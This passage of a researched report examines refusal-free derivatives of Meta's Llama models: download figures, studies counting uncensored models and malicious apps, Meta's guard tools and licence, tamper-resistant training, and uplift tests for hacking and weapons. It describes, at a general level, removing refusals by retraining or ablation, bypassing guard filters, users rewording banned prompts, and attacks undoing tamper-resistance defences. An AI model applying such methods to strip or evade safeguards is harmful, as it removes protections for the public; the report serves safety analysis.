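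Hugging Face counts a model's downloads over the last 30 days and over the whole life of its repository. The monthly figure is a poor measure of how many people downloaded a model when it was new. The all-time figure should never fall, but in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a user who records these totals daily showed that three popular models lost between 3.6% and 10.4% of theirs within five days in June 2026. One fell from 19.7 million to 18.0 million. Hugging Face's staff replied that this was a known issue they were working on.

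### What Ollama counts

Users download a model from Ollama with a "pull" command, and Ollama's library shows a number of pulls for each model without defining the term. Each model comes in many versions, which differ in size and compression and appear to share one counter. In June 2026, Ollama's page for *llama3.1:8b-text-q6_K*, a compressed copy of the 8B base model, showed 116.5 million pulls. That is far too many for such an obscure file, but it fits the total for the whole Llama 3.1 family. That total includes pulls of the 405B, but nobody outside Ollama can separate them.

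The library's numbers also changed strangely in early 2026. The table compares Ollama's lists from late January and May for six models that few people still discuss.

| Model | Versions offered | January 2026 | May 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 3.2 | 9 | 241,400 | 430,300 | 189,000 |
| EXAONE Deep | 13 | 428,200 | 735,000 | 307,000 |
| Mistral OpenOrca | 17 | 301,500 | 649,400 | 348,000 |
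| Orca 2 | 33 | 258,600 | 880,800 | 622,000 |
| Yarn Llama 2 | 67 | 271,900 | 893,900 | 622,000 |
| Xwin-LM | 80 | 278,500 | 902,600 | 624,000 |

The last three, all over a year old, are unlikely to have each gained almost exactly the same number of new users. The gain rises with the number of versions on offer, then levels off somewhere above 30. Software that goes through the library and downloads up to about 30 versions of each model would produce this pattern, and a change in how Ollama counts might too.

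Dolphin 2.9 has 53 versions and Hermes 3 has 65, so both probably received the same 620,000 or so automatic pulls. Dolphin gained about a million pulls over the period and Hermes 3 about 770,000, so roughly 400,000 and 150,000 of these, respectively, were not automatic. The January figures are therefore more reliable, though they are also inflated, since many forgotten models already had between 240,000 and 300,000 pulls by then.

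### Llama's derivatives beside Meta's originals

The next table gives Ollama's pulls for both months. Dolphin 3.0 is a later model from the Dolphin family, built on Llama 3.1 8B.

| Model | Maker | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Meta | 14.4 million | 23.8 million |
| Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3, 8B and 70B | Cognitive Computations | 896,000 | 1.9 million |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | Meta | 109.3 million | 114.1 million |
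| Dolphin 3.0, 8B | Dolphin family | 3.6 million | 3.8 million |
| Hermes 3, 3B to 405B | Nous Research | 533,900 | 1.3 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Meta | 3.1 million | 3.8 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B, edited | huihui-ai | – | 31,800 (April) |

Ollama's *Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3* page, in a copy saved in May 2026, also gives a figure of 942,600 for Dolphin 2.9, while the library list saved the same day gives 1.9 million. The smaller figure fits a date between the two lists, so the model's own page was probably out of date.

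In the January figures, Dolphin 2.9 had about 6% as many pulls as Meta's Llama 3, and Dolphin 3.0 had about 3% as many as Llama 3.1. The edited Llama 3.3, which Ollama hosts under its maker's account rather than in the main library, had about 1% as many as the original. These ratios are more useful than the totals because some of the distortions affect both counts. Background pulls still inflate the smaller count proportionally more, so the true shares are probably lower.

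Dolphin's share was lower at the start. A copy of Ollama's library from May 2024, about a month after Llama 3 came out, lists models in order of pulls and has Dolphin 2.9 just below one with 47,900. A copy from about the same time shows 1.3 million pulls for Meta's Llama 3, so Dolphin had less than 4% as many. Refusal-free versions were available within days, but most people who ran Llama 3 through Ollama that spring used Meta's version.

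A pull of a Dolphin model doesn't show that the user wanted a model without refusals. Ollama describes Dolphin 3.0 as suited to coding, mathematics and general use on a home computer, without using the word "uncensored". Some of its 3.6 million pulls must have come from people who wanted a good small assistant. The count for Hermes 3 has a similar problem, and the table includes it only because the model's maker says it is uncensored.

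The Hugging Face figures are sparser and come from different dates. The listings for Meta's original models come from other companies' websites and do not specify the period they cover.

| Model | Downloads | Date of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B | 7.3 million, period not stated | June 2026 |
| huihui-ai's edited Llama 3.1 8B | 213 in a month | December 2024 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, base | 155,315, period not stated | May 2026 |
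| Hermes 3 405B | 570, probably in a month | July 2026 |
| Hermes 3 405B, 8-bit copy | 73, probably in a month | July 2026 |

The count for Meta's 8B comes from canirunaimodel.vercel.app's *llama3.1 8b*, a page on a site that estimates which models a computer can run. The count for its 405B comes from Endor Labs' *meta-llama/Llama-3.1-405B*, a security company's listing. Both are weak sources. The Hermes figures come from dommii's collection *LLMs*, a user's list of models on Hugging Face. They reflect demand almost two years after the launch, when newer and smaller models had overtaken Hermes, not how many people downloaded it in August 2024. Still, 570 requests a month is consistent with a model that few people had the hardware to run.

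Every row in the table undercounts downloads because copies under other names have their own counters. The page for huihui-ai's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated* lists eight compressed versions, two models trained further from it and three merges with other models, all counted separately. Meta's originals are undercounted in the same way. For example, an account named FILM6912 uploaded its own copy of the 405B instruct model to Hugging Face as *Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct*, which had ten monthly downloads in January 2025. Adding the downloads of all such copies together would bring back the double counting that Hugging Face's rules are meant to prevent.

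### How many uncensored models there are

Searching for the word "uncensored" misses models whose makers describe them badly or not at all. Lin and colleagues tried to find these models by tracing how models are related. They gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face, using 15 search terms such as "uncensored" and "lewd", the names of 41 well-known model families and two smaller sources. They drew a graph linking each model to the models and datasets it came from. A model with an empty description is probably uncensored if one of its parents is a toxic dataset.

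The researchers labelled 1,218 uncensored and 1,218 censored models, trained a neural network to extend those labels to the rest of the graph, and counted 11,598 uncensored models as of July 2025. The network correctly classified 98.9% of models with known labels, compared with 74.2% for a search of model descriptions for terms indicating an uncensored model. In a test with 55 harmful questions, a sample of the models it had classified as uncensored answered 69% on average, while censored models answered 23%. Its mistakes included classifying Meta's Llama 3.2 1B as uncensored, because the model's page carries warnings about its output, and missing a Llama 3 8B derivative with "uncensored" in its name.

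The study counts any model without proper content filtering and safeguards as "uncensored", whether or not anyone removed them. This broad definition affects its most striking result, that 25 of the models had over a million downloads each. The most downloaded, at almost 20 million, is Mistral 7B, a base model that never had refusals to remove. Four more of the top ten are GPT-Neo and GPT-J models, which reached Hugging Face around March 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and none of the top ten is a Llama 3 model.

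Those ten models account for about 85 million downloads, nearly half of the roughly 179 million implied by the average of 15,461 per model. Most of the ten are general-purpose releases. Only about 8% of the 11,598 models passed 10,000 downloads. The typical refusal-free model uploaded by a hobbyist has few users, and the models with millions of downloads are mostly ones that people chose for reasons other than the lack of refusals.

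In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs used a narrower definition, looking only for models whose makers had deliberately removed safety behaviour. It searched Hugging Face with 55 terms in English, Chinese and Japanese, collected everything that 15 prolific makers had published, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 sort the 17,727 results. This gave 3,471 original models, 8,164 compressed copies of them, 547 mergers and 178 datasets from January 2024 to early March 2026. No person checked the sorting, and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate.

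The two studies' counts agree more closely than their definitions suggest. Lin and colleagues found that 8,647 of their 11,598 models, about 75%, were compressed copies, and 10a Labs classified two-thirds of its entries as such. Excluding the copies, each study counted roughly three thousand different models.

Roughly 30% of the 10a Labs entries descend from Llama. Western models account for 57% of all entries, and Llama for 52% of the Western entries whose origin is known. The Llama figure covers every generation from Llama 2 to the newest, so it doesn't separate out Llama 3's share. Alibaba's Qwen has about the same overall share as Llama, at 80% of the 38% of entries with Chinese origins. Chinese models were the starting point for 1% of new entries in early 2024 and have been the starting point for 43% to 55% each quarter since spring 2025.

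Before November 2025, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month. A new tool then made it possible to create one with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 a month. Llama 3 was more than a year and a half old by then, so newer models account for much of the growth.

### What people built with them

Applications are better evidence of use than downloads, because someone had to write each one. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing program code, that run on an uncensored model, recommend one or choose one by default. General chatbots make up 37%. Cybersecurity tools and programs that process documents make up 16% each, and 92 projects are for sexual role-play or stories. GitHub users give stars to code they like, and these projects have about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each, so most are probably one-person experiments.

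Dolphin models power 499 of the projects, or 30%. Some Dolphin models are built on Mistral's models rather than Llama, and 10a Labs does not give the split. It attributes Dolphin's lead mainly to Ollama, which offers the models in its main library, so a developer can add one with a single command. Easy installation matters more to developers than having hundreds of models to choose from. Ollama appears in the instructions for 43% of the projects, and direct downloads from Hugging Face in 14%. New projects also began to multiply in mid-2025, months before the new tool increased the supply of models.

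10a Labs classified 411 of the projects, 25%, as "explicitly malicious", meaning that their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that exploits the lack of safeguards. It called the other 75% "ambiguous" and had no category for harmless projects. One limitation is that the study relied on a single pass by an AI classifier, with no human check. At least 145 of the 411 malicious projects must be something other than cybersecurity tools or malware generators, because the data contain only 257 of the former and nine of the latter.

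Lin and colleagues reached a much lower figure, about 6%. Two security professionals spent seven days reading GitHub projects, found 229 that ran on uncensored models and agreed that 14 served malicious purposes, all of them erotic role-play or storytelling. They judged most of the rest to be harmless programs for running a model at home.

Part of the gap comes from the searches. Lin and colleagues searched for the names of particular models, while 10a Labs also used terms describing applications, which would turn up more projects that advertise having no limits. The 10a Labs data also extend eight months later. But it probably also matters that one figure relies on human judgment and the other on a classifier. The human figure is more reliable for the projects it covers, and the 25% is better read as the share of projects that one company's classifier labeled malicious.

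10a Labs argues that even in ambiguous projects the missing safeguards are a deliberate choice. That is true of a chatbot that advertises itself as uncensored, but doubtful for a program that summarises documents with Dolphin. The program's developer may have wanted a small model that Ollama could install at once, or one that would not refuse halfway through a batch of files.

Use was heavier and harm clearer on websites. Lin and colleagues examined 853 sites that advertised uncensored AI services and identified the models behind 65 of them. Of these, 52 ran on at least one uncensored open model. Erotic role-play was offered by 37 and help with hacking or malicious code by ten. The researchers count erotic role-play as a malicious service, although much of it involves only consenting adults and fiction. The three models these sites used most all predate Llama 3, including MythoMax, which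 was built on Llama 2.

One of the sites, Muah.AI, is an erotic role-play service with more than 14,000 active users on its Discord forum. It ran a compressed copy of Dolphin 2.9 Llama 3 8B, a model released in spring 2024, under the name "LLMv2 (NSFW)". 404 Media reported that the service held prompts describing child sexual abuse. Muah.AI bans such prompts and had begun to remove them, but Lin and colleagues found users rewording them to get past the rules. Subscriptions cost between $19.99 and $99.99 a month, and at least 183 accounts had reported paying.

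None of those users had to download a model. The site needed only one copy, which might count as a single download, and thousands of people could then use it. Download figures can therefore understate how many people talk to these models, even when they overstate how many run them at home.

### Why deleting one repository removes little

The Muah.AI copy came from an account called QuantFactory, which had compressed the Dolphin team's model and posted it under its own name. The copy would have stayed up even if the team had deleted the original. Compression does little to restore refusals. When Lin and colleagues tested a sample of compressed models, those models answered 68% of harmful questions, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

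10a Labs calculated that each original model has 2.4 compressed copies on average, but the number varies widely. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of the 192 originals by huihui-ai, who edited Llama 3.3. The makers and copiers are mostly different people. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original, and only 24% of them also repackaged models. The copiers use whatever is public, apparently without arranging anything with the makers.

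Other sites then copy models from Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found 3,826 of the uncensored models in their study, a third of the total, on at least one of five other platforms, mostly OpenCSG and ModelScope. Someone who wants a model taken down would have to persuade each site separately, and Hugging Face acts mainly on user reports.

Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, though, and mradermacher alone made 2,905 of them, or 36%, partly by taking users' requests. 10a Labs calls this the narrowest point in the supply and suggests that action against these accounts would affect more models than action against the original makers. Such action would inconvenience users for a while, but compressing a model is routine work, as 3thn showed with Dolphin 8B, and other accounts could take over.

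Triangle104, the account with the second-largest number of copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs had collected its data, along with all 936 of its compressed models. 10a Labs doesn't say who removed the account or why. It says copies of the models persist elsewhere, but not how many a user could still find. The original makers' repositories were separate from Triangle104's, so anyone with one of those originals could compress it again.

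## Which of Meta's safety layers still worked on a downloaded copy?

In April 2024 Meta described a "system-centric approach" to safety, with protections "at every layer of the development stack". Only two of those layers, the filtering of the training data and the training to refuse, were built into the weights, and anyone with a downloaded copy could remove the refusals. The other technical layers were separate programs that users had to choose to install. The licence had force only if Meta found out who had broken it and acted.

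### The layers Meta described

In the April post, Meta distinguished between measures that only a model's maker can take and those that work only when a developer builds them into an application. As the maker, Meta filtered the training text, trained the instruct models to refuse, and asked experts inside and outside the company to attack them. It supplied developers with software and advice for their part.

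Meta's evidence for the refusals comes from its own tests, which used more than 4,000 adversarial and borderline prompts for each language or capability. Without any filter, Llama 3.1 405B broke Meta's safety policy much less often than another open model, though it also refused more harmless prompts. Meta also found that the 405B, when run with its guard model, Llama Guard, was at least as safe as two commercial systems in every supported language. This was a fair way to compare it with complete commercial products, but Meta's claim of matching closed rivals never covered the weights alone. Nobody outside Meta can check the results, because the prompts are private and Meta didn't name the competitors.

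A guard model checks another model's conversations for unsafe content. Meta released Llama Guard 2 with Llama 3, and Llama Guard 3 with Llama 3.1. According to Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B*, the company made the newer guard by training the 8B base model to label a prompt or an answer as safe or unsafe. If the text is unsafe, the guard also names the category, one of 14 including violent crime, child sexual exploitation and indiscriminate weapons. The application can then block the prompt before the main model sees it, or the answer before the user does. A developer can make the filter stricter or looser by choosing a cut-off for the probability that the guard assigns to "unsafe".

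In Meta's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 93.1% of harmful answers in English and wrongly flagged 4.0% of harmless ones, while Llama Guard 2 wrongly flagged 8.1%. In the other languages, Llama Guard 3 caught 80.5% of harmful answers. Meta wrote the test around the guard's own categories and acknowledged that any guard does better on a test that matches its policy.

In July Meta added Prompt Guard, a smaller filter that sorts incoming text into harmless text, jailbreaks and prompt injections. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that the model reads for a user, such as a command in a web page to forward the user's emails. Code Shield, which Meta released in April, screens code written by a model for security flaws. Meta said its own staff had used it that year to stop tens of thousands of insecure suggestions. The Responsible Use Guide advises developers on how to combine these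 tools. Meta also worked with cloud companies, including Amazon's AWS, so that they would offer safety tools alongside the models.

Meta ran all the safety layers for Meta AI, its assistant in Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, on its own servers, where users could not turn them off. It filtered both prompts and answers. If someone asked how to steal money from their boss, a classifier would spot the request and the assistant would decline to help. Meta also wrote guidelines for political questions and retrained the model on user complaints.

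### What arrives with the download

The table lists each safety layer as it applies to someone running a downloaded copy of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1 on their own machine.

| Layer | What it acts on | Who has to run it | In the weights? | Can the owner of a private copy get rid of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering of training text | what the model learns | Meta, before release | yes | no, but further training can add what Meta left out |
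| Refusal training | the model's own answers | Meta, before release | yes, in the instruct models | yes, by retraining or editing, or by starting from the base model |
| Llama Guard 2 and 3 | prompts and answers | the developer | no | yes, by not installing it |
| Prompt Guard | incoming text | the developer | no | yes, by not installing it |
| Code Shield | code the model writes | the developer | no | yes, by not installing it |
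| Responsible Use Guide | the developer's decisions | the developer | no | yes, by ignoring it |
| Licence and acceptable use policy | what people may legally do | Meta, by enforcing it | no, but the terms cover every copy | no, but they can ignore it until Meta acts |

Removing the refusals doesn't affect Llama Guard. It classifies text the same way whichever model wrote it, so it would screen Dolphin's answers as well as those of Meta's instruct model. A business that wanted both Dolphin's flexibility and a filter could run the two together. The private user's copy is unfiltered only because the user hasn't installed Llama Guard.

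Even a well-meaning hobbyist has a reason to leave out Llama Guard 3. It has as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B, so running the two together roughly doubles the memory needed. Meta offered an 8-bit version, but the file is only about 40% smaller. On a single gaming card, most people would rather use that memory for a better model.

Prompt Guard and Code Shield do not protect other people from the owner of a downloaded copy. Prompt Guard looks for attacks on an application, and someone typing requests into their own copy is not attacking one. Code Shield looks for security flaws in generated code, but a person who wants to write malware doesn't care about those flaws. Prompt Guard can still help a home user whose model reads web pages or emails, because it may catch instructions that a stranger has hidden there.

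Filtering of the training text is the only technical layer that remains after someone removes the refusals. Its effect is limited because Meta filtered out only certain kinds of website. Removing everything a person could misuse would have meant deleting much of chemistry and computer security.

### Meta's case

The strongest argument for Meta's layers rests on the fact that most people use a language model through a product somebody else runs, such as a bank's customer service bot or a school's homework helper. The operator has a reputation to lose and users who will try to make the product misbehave. Meta said in July that it was committed to helping developers protect against "adversarial users who aim to exploit Llama capabilities". The layers are useful for that, since a user who tricks the model past its refusals still has to get the answer past the guard.

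Safety also depends on context that a model lacks, such as whether a question about overdoses comes from a hospital pharmacist or a teenager. An application's developers can know who their users are, but Meta would have to choose one policy for everyone if it put all the protection into the model. From this point of view, tools that each developer can adjust are better engineering than a stricter model.

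In a letter published with Llama 3.1 and quoted by Platformer, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that most of people's concerns about AI involve unintentional harm, and that open models should be safer in this respect because many more people can examine them. That is plausible for flaws such as bias or insecure code, but it doesn't apply to someone who removes the refusals on purpose.

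The 405B matched Meta's description better than the smaller models did. Platformer reported that 25 companies would offer Llama 3.1 through their cloud services, and few developers had the hardware to run the 405B themselves. Those companies could add filters and close accounts, much as OpenAI can. How well this worked depended on what each host chose to run.

Building a guard model can also require a model that does not refuse. To teach Llama Guard 3 to recognise attacks that misuse a model's ability to run code, Meta needed examples of a model complying with such requests, and it generated them with what the card calls a "non-safety-tuned" model. Outside researchers who build filters may therefore need one too.

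### The critics' case

Meta describes a developer who wants protection and a user who may be hostile. A person who runs a private copy is both, so the developer's tools do nothing if that person has bad intentions. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, made this argument late in 2024 in *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction*, calling the safety layer "an optional download you have to manually install" and saying the acceptable use policy "has no teeth".

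Transformer's best evidence comes from Meta. Its researchers had tested how often Llama 3 complied with clearly malicious requests, found rates of up to 26%, and wrote that "we expect that guardrails will be added as a best practice in all deployments". Some deployments will certainly lack guardrails, and the makers of refusal-free versions say so openly. A safety assessment that assumes every deployment has a filter leaves out the cases where a filter would matter most. The Dolphin card has the same gap, since Cognitive Computations advised only people who offer the model as a service to add a safety layer.

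Operators who sell access to an uncensored model fall between the careful business and the private user. Muah.AI, a role-play site that ran a copy of Dolphin 8B, controlled its own server and could have run Llama Guard at little cost. But Llama Guard 3 treats all erotica as unsafe, and erotica is what the site's customers were paying for. Such an operator would have to retrain the guard to allow sex between adults and still catch child abuse. Meta published instructions for retraining it, so an operator who wanted to do this could.

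Guard models sometimes fail even when someone runs them. Researchers have published ways to get harmful text past such filters, and Meta acknowledges on Llama Guard 3's model card that attacks could bypass it.

Transformer acknowledges that people can also trick ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini into harmful answers, but notes that their makers can respond afterwards and Meta cannot. Its conclusion that Meta's safeguards amount to "little more than a strongly-worded statement" is too strong for public chatbots, where a filter does stop some hostile users, but nearly accurate for a private copy. In April, Meta came close to admitting this when it wrote that some measures work only if the developer applies them, but it did not explain what happens when a developer doesn't want to.

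### Did anyone enforce the licence?

Neither Meta nor Hugging Face appears to have publicly enforced Meta's licence against a refusal-free version of Llama 3 or Llama 3.1. This is hard to prove, because some uploaders may have received private requests to delete a model, which would leave no trace. Nobody has explained why Triangle104's account disappeared in 2026. But the best-known versions stayed up under their makers' names, and Ollama still offered Dolphin 2.9 in its main library two years after the model came out.

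Some makers broke the licence in ways Meta could have spotted without investigating. The Llama 3 licence requires anyone who distributes a model made from Llama 3 to begin its name with "Llama 3", but the Dolphin team put "Dolphin" first. DevsDoCode labelled a derivative with the Apache 2.0 licence, which Meta had not granted. Meta had little to gain from pursuing hobbyists over such details, but if it ignored breaches this visible, it was unlikely to pursue those on private computers.

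It is also doubtful that removing refusals broke the terms. The acceptable use policy for these models lists forbidden uses, such as violence, fraud and the exploitation of children, and editing a model and posting it is not obviously one of them. Meta had also invited developers to set their own policies, so if it had accused Hartford of a breach, it would have had to explain why his policy did not count.

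The clearest public test of Meta's acceptable use policy came in November 2024, when Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had used Llama models to develop AI tools. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, replied that any such use was "unauthorised and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A few days later, Meta announced that the US military could use its models. Transformer took Montgomery's reply as proof that the policy was empty, since Meta had no way to make the researchers stop. A licence can still have some effect on a company that can be sued, but it has almost none on a foreign army or an anonymous hobbyist.

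Any rule would have been easier to enforce on Hugging Face, which holds the files. But Hugging Face mostly waits for users to report a model, and it has reasons to tolerate refusal-free versions, since researchers use them and much of their use is lawful.

### Refusals that are meant to survive tampering

If neither filters nor legal action can reach a private copy, the protection has to be in the weights and be hard to remove. Researchers call this tamper resistance, and they first tried it seriously on Llama 3 8B. In August 2024, Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues published a method that simulates attempts to remove the protection during training.

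Ordinary safety training adjusts the weights until the model behaves well. Tamirisa's team added simulated attacks. In each round, the software fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, measures how much of the unwanted behaviour has returned, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less next time. A further term in the training objective keeps the model's ordinary abilities from degrading. Over many rounds, the weights should reach a point where harmful fine-tuning makes slow progress. The team applied this method both to refusals and to knowledge useful for making weapons, and reported that the protection lasted through hundreds of steps of hostile training, whereas a few steps usually undo ordinary refusals.

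Before the end of the year, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested this and a similar defence, and found that small changes to how they ran the attack could undo the protection. They concluded that such defences are very hard to evaluate and that a test can easily make them look stronger than they are. The defences are weak because the defender has to guess which attacks to rehearse against, while an attacker with the finished model can try others.

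The defences in Young's 2026 review fit this pattern. The one trained against ablation held up fairly well against it, while those built against harmful fine-tuning failed when the attacker used ablation. An attacker with a private copy can keep trying indefinitely without anyone seeing the failures. Once one person succeeds and posts the result, everyone else can download it.

Dolphin and Hermes 3 came from base models, so even refusals that nobody could remove would not have stopped them. Some researchers are now trying instead to leave dangerous knowledge out of the weights. In August 2026, the AI company AE Studio (2026) announced joint work with Anthropic on what it calls modular training. The developer keeps particular kinds of dangerous knowledge, such as advanced virology, in separate parts of the model during training, then removes those parts before release. One training run can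 therefore produce a full version for trusted users and a reduced one for the public. AE Studio said such a model performed as well as several models trained separately from scratch.

AE Studio also claimed that the released model behaved as if it had never learned the material, even after simulated attackers tried to train it back in. If so, removing the refusals would help an attacker much less, because the model wouldn't know the answers. However, the claim comes from a press release, and the company chose the attackers. Success with virology also wouldn't guarantee success with hacking, which the company lists as another target. Much of what a hacker knows is ordinary programming, so it is harder to remove without making the model worse at code.

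### What Meta did next

Meta's later policy puts more weight on deciding which models to release. In February 2025 it published the *Frontier AI Framework*, which sets rules for the risks of cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. A model that gave significant help towards a catastrophic attack would stay inside the company until Meta had reduced the risk, and Meta would stop developing a model that could uniquely enable one. Meta cannot reverse a release of open weights, so its main control over them is the decision whether to release them.

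In April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, its first model without open weights, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) describes the stricter safety rules that accompanied the release. They cover the risk that a model acts beyond its developers' control, and they apply the same standards to open models, closed models and models that customers access over the internet. Meta tests each model before and after adding safeguards. For an open release, the test without removable safeguards is more informative, because users decide which safeguards to keep.

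In its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for the model's deployment "within Meta AI", where Meta runs the filters and automated systems monitor live traffic for problems it did not foresee. Nothing monitors a downloaded copy, so that judgement does not apply to one.

Four months later, on 10 August 2026, Meta returned to open weights with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. According to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026), it is meant to run on a home computer with one consumer graphics card. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that it was Meta's first open-weight release since Llama 4, 16 months earlier, and its first under the Apache 2.0 licence.

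*Muse Glimmer 30B*, which the software company Unsloth published with its own copy of the model, reproduces Meta's model card. Meta states there that Muse Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under its rules because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. Meta assessed the model anyway and rated every catastrophic risk as moderate or lower. It tested for chemical and biological risks, but it inferred the ratings for hacking and loss of control from those of Muse Spark. That inference is reasonable as far as ability goes, since a weaker model should not be more dangerous than a stronger one.

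The rest of the card follows the 2024 pattern. Meta trained the model with examples of safe behaviour and with rewards for following its policies, and it "strongly" recommends adding guardrails. It also ran safety tests on the model combined with prompt and answer filters, so those results don't describe a bare copy. The listed training measures include no defence against someone who retrains or edits the weights. This matters more for Glimmer than it did for the 405B, because Glimmer's compressed form takes up less than 20 GB, so many more people can run and alter it.

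The legal layer is weaker for Glimmer than it was for Llama. The Llama licences made the acceptable use policy a condition, whereas Apache 2.0 lets people use and modify a model for any purpose. Meta mentions a usage policy on the Glimmer card, but users who ignore it keep the right to use the model. The practical loss is probably small, because Meta did little with the old terms.

The next release came closer to addressing the critics. On 15 October 2026 Meta published the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 as Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), the company wrote that open weights "carry their own considerations" and that it had therefore given the model extra safety training. The Meta team behind PyTorch, an AI programming library, wrote in *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) that this training should make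 the model more robust against misuse "as a standalone model without system guardrails".

That is the private user's situation, which Meta had left to the developer in its 2024 posts. The claim is still limited, because a model that refuses more reliably without a filter can be as easy to edit as before. Meta doesn't claim in either post that the training survives changes to the weights, and in both it recommends a tool for training the model further. Meta also reported that the model met the thresholds in its rules, but it had not published the full evaluation when it released the model.

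Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, about twice as many as Llama 3.1 405B, so its size should again limit who can alter it. Meta's example of a home setup was two Apple desktops with 512 GB of memory each. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not release its most advanced technology openly, for security and performance reasons. Meta had recently launched a stronger model, Muse Wonder, without releasing its weights.

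## How much more dangerous was Llama without its refusals?

Removing the refusals made Llama far more likely to answer dangerous questions but barely changed its knowledge. In tests by FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, the share of questions about biological weapons that Llama 3.1 405B answered rose from 3% to 80%. It is much less certain that those answers would have helped an attacker. Before releasing the 405B, Meta ran two experiments with human participants, one on hacking and one on weapons, and neither found that the model gave people a significant advantage over having only the internet. The hacking experiment was too small to rule out a modest advantage, and Meta has not stated whether the model in the weapons experiment still refused requests.

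A model adds danger only if it agrees to help, its help is correct, and the person could not easily have got the same help elsewhere. Refusal rates measure only how often it agrees. Uplift is the advantage a person gains from a model over the tools they already had, such as a search engine. Removing refusals adds no knowledge to a model, so an altered copy should be about as useful to an attacker as a version Meta had never trained to refuse. Test results for such a version therefore also apply to altered copies, while tests of the ordinary model may miss what those copies can do.

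### The hacking experiment

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis et al., July 2024) describes how Meta tested the 405B as a hacker's assistant in a study of 62 Meta employees. Half had experience breaking into computer systems, for instance as professional security testers, and half had technical backgrounds but no such experience.

Each participant had an hour to take control of a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour to take control of a different one using the search engine and the 405B. Half of each group received the two machines in the opposite order, so that any difference in difficulty would cancel out. The researchers divided the task into four phases: finding out what the machine was running, spotting a weakness, using it to get in, and gaining full control.

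The 31 novices completed 32 phases without the model and 39 with it, out of a possible 124 each time. They finished comparable phases about nine minutes faster with the model. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with it. Neither difference in phases completed was statistically significant. Chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about a third of the time for the novices (p = 0.34) and about three quarters of the time for the experts (p = 0.75). No novice gained full control of a machine in either hour.

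Meta accurately reported that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" from the 405B in any of its cyber evaluations, but the experiment could only have detected a large effect, as Meta's Wan and colleagues acknowledged. They also wrote that they could not tell whether the novices' gain came from the model, chance or a flaw in the design. Participants always used the model in the second hour, so they may have benefited from what they learned in the first, which would make the model look more useful than it was. Other features made it look less useful. Some participants were short of time in the second hour, and one waited for long answers to finish in case the observers wanted them.

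The targets were also easy. Most user ratings on the site that hosts the practice machines put both in the lowest three of ten difficulty categories. A novice with a week to spend, or an expert facing a harder target, might have gained more or less from the model.

How directly the result applies to refusal-free copies depends on whether the tested model still refused. Meta's Wan and colleagues gave participants an "unmoderated" 405B but did not define the word. In a separate test in the same paper, they used "helpful-only" versions of Llama 3 so that safety training would not hide what the models could do. "Unmoderated" probably also means that the model's refusals had been removed, although it could mean only that no guard model was screening the conversation. If the refusals had been removed, the test shows that an hour with such a model in mid-2024 gave beginners at most a modest advantage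 against easy targets.

In 250 tests of spear phishing, which is fraud by messages written for one particular person, each helpful-only model tried to persuade a victim, simulated by another language model, to compromise their security. Human graders scored a small sample for persuasiveness from 1 to 5, giving the 405B an average of 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. An automatic judge also rated Qwen 2 72B, an open-weight model, as significantly more successful than the 405B. This is better evidence against added risk than the hacking experiment, because it compares the 405B with a model that attackers could already download. However, the simulated victim may be easier or harder to fool than a person.

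Meta's researchers also let the 405B attack a computer by itself 23 times. It found the services running on the target but never broke in through a weakness. Meta's researchers used a simple set-up and noted that Google researchers had improved scores on an earlier version of Meta's benchmark by up to 20 times by giving models better tools. A skilled attacker might therefore have got more out of the 405B.

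### The weapons experiment

The chemical and biological experiment had a separate control group. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta recruited people with relevant experience and put them in teams of two. Some teams had no formal scientific training, and others had some training and practical experience. Each team spent six hours writing a plan for a fictitious attack. The control teams could use only the internet, while the others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web, run code, and draw on hundreds of scientific papers.

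Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored the plans on qualities such as scientific accuracy, detail and the probability of success. The teams with Llama did not score significantly higher. This was true for each model, 70B and 405B, and for each type of scenario, chemical and biological. Meta concluded that releasing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

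The design is stronger than that of the hacking experiment, because the teams with and without the model worked under the same conditions. But Meta published much less detail, giving neither the number of teams nor their scores. Meta says a preliminary study confirmed that the sample was large enough, but without those figures outsiders can't work out how large an advantage the experiment might have missed. A written plan also doesn't test laboratory work, where a model might help someone fix a failed step or might confidently give them bad advice.

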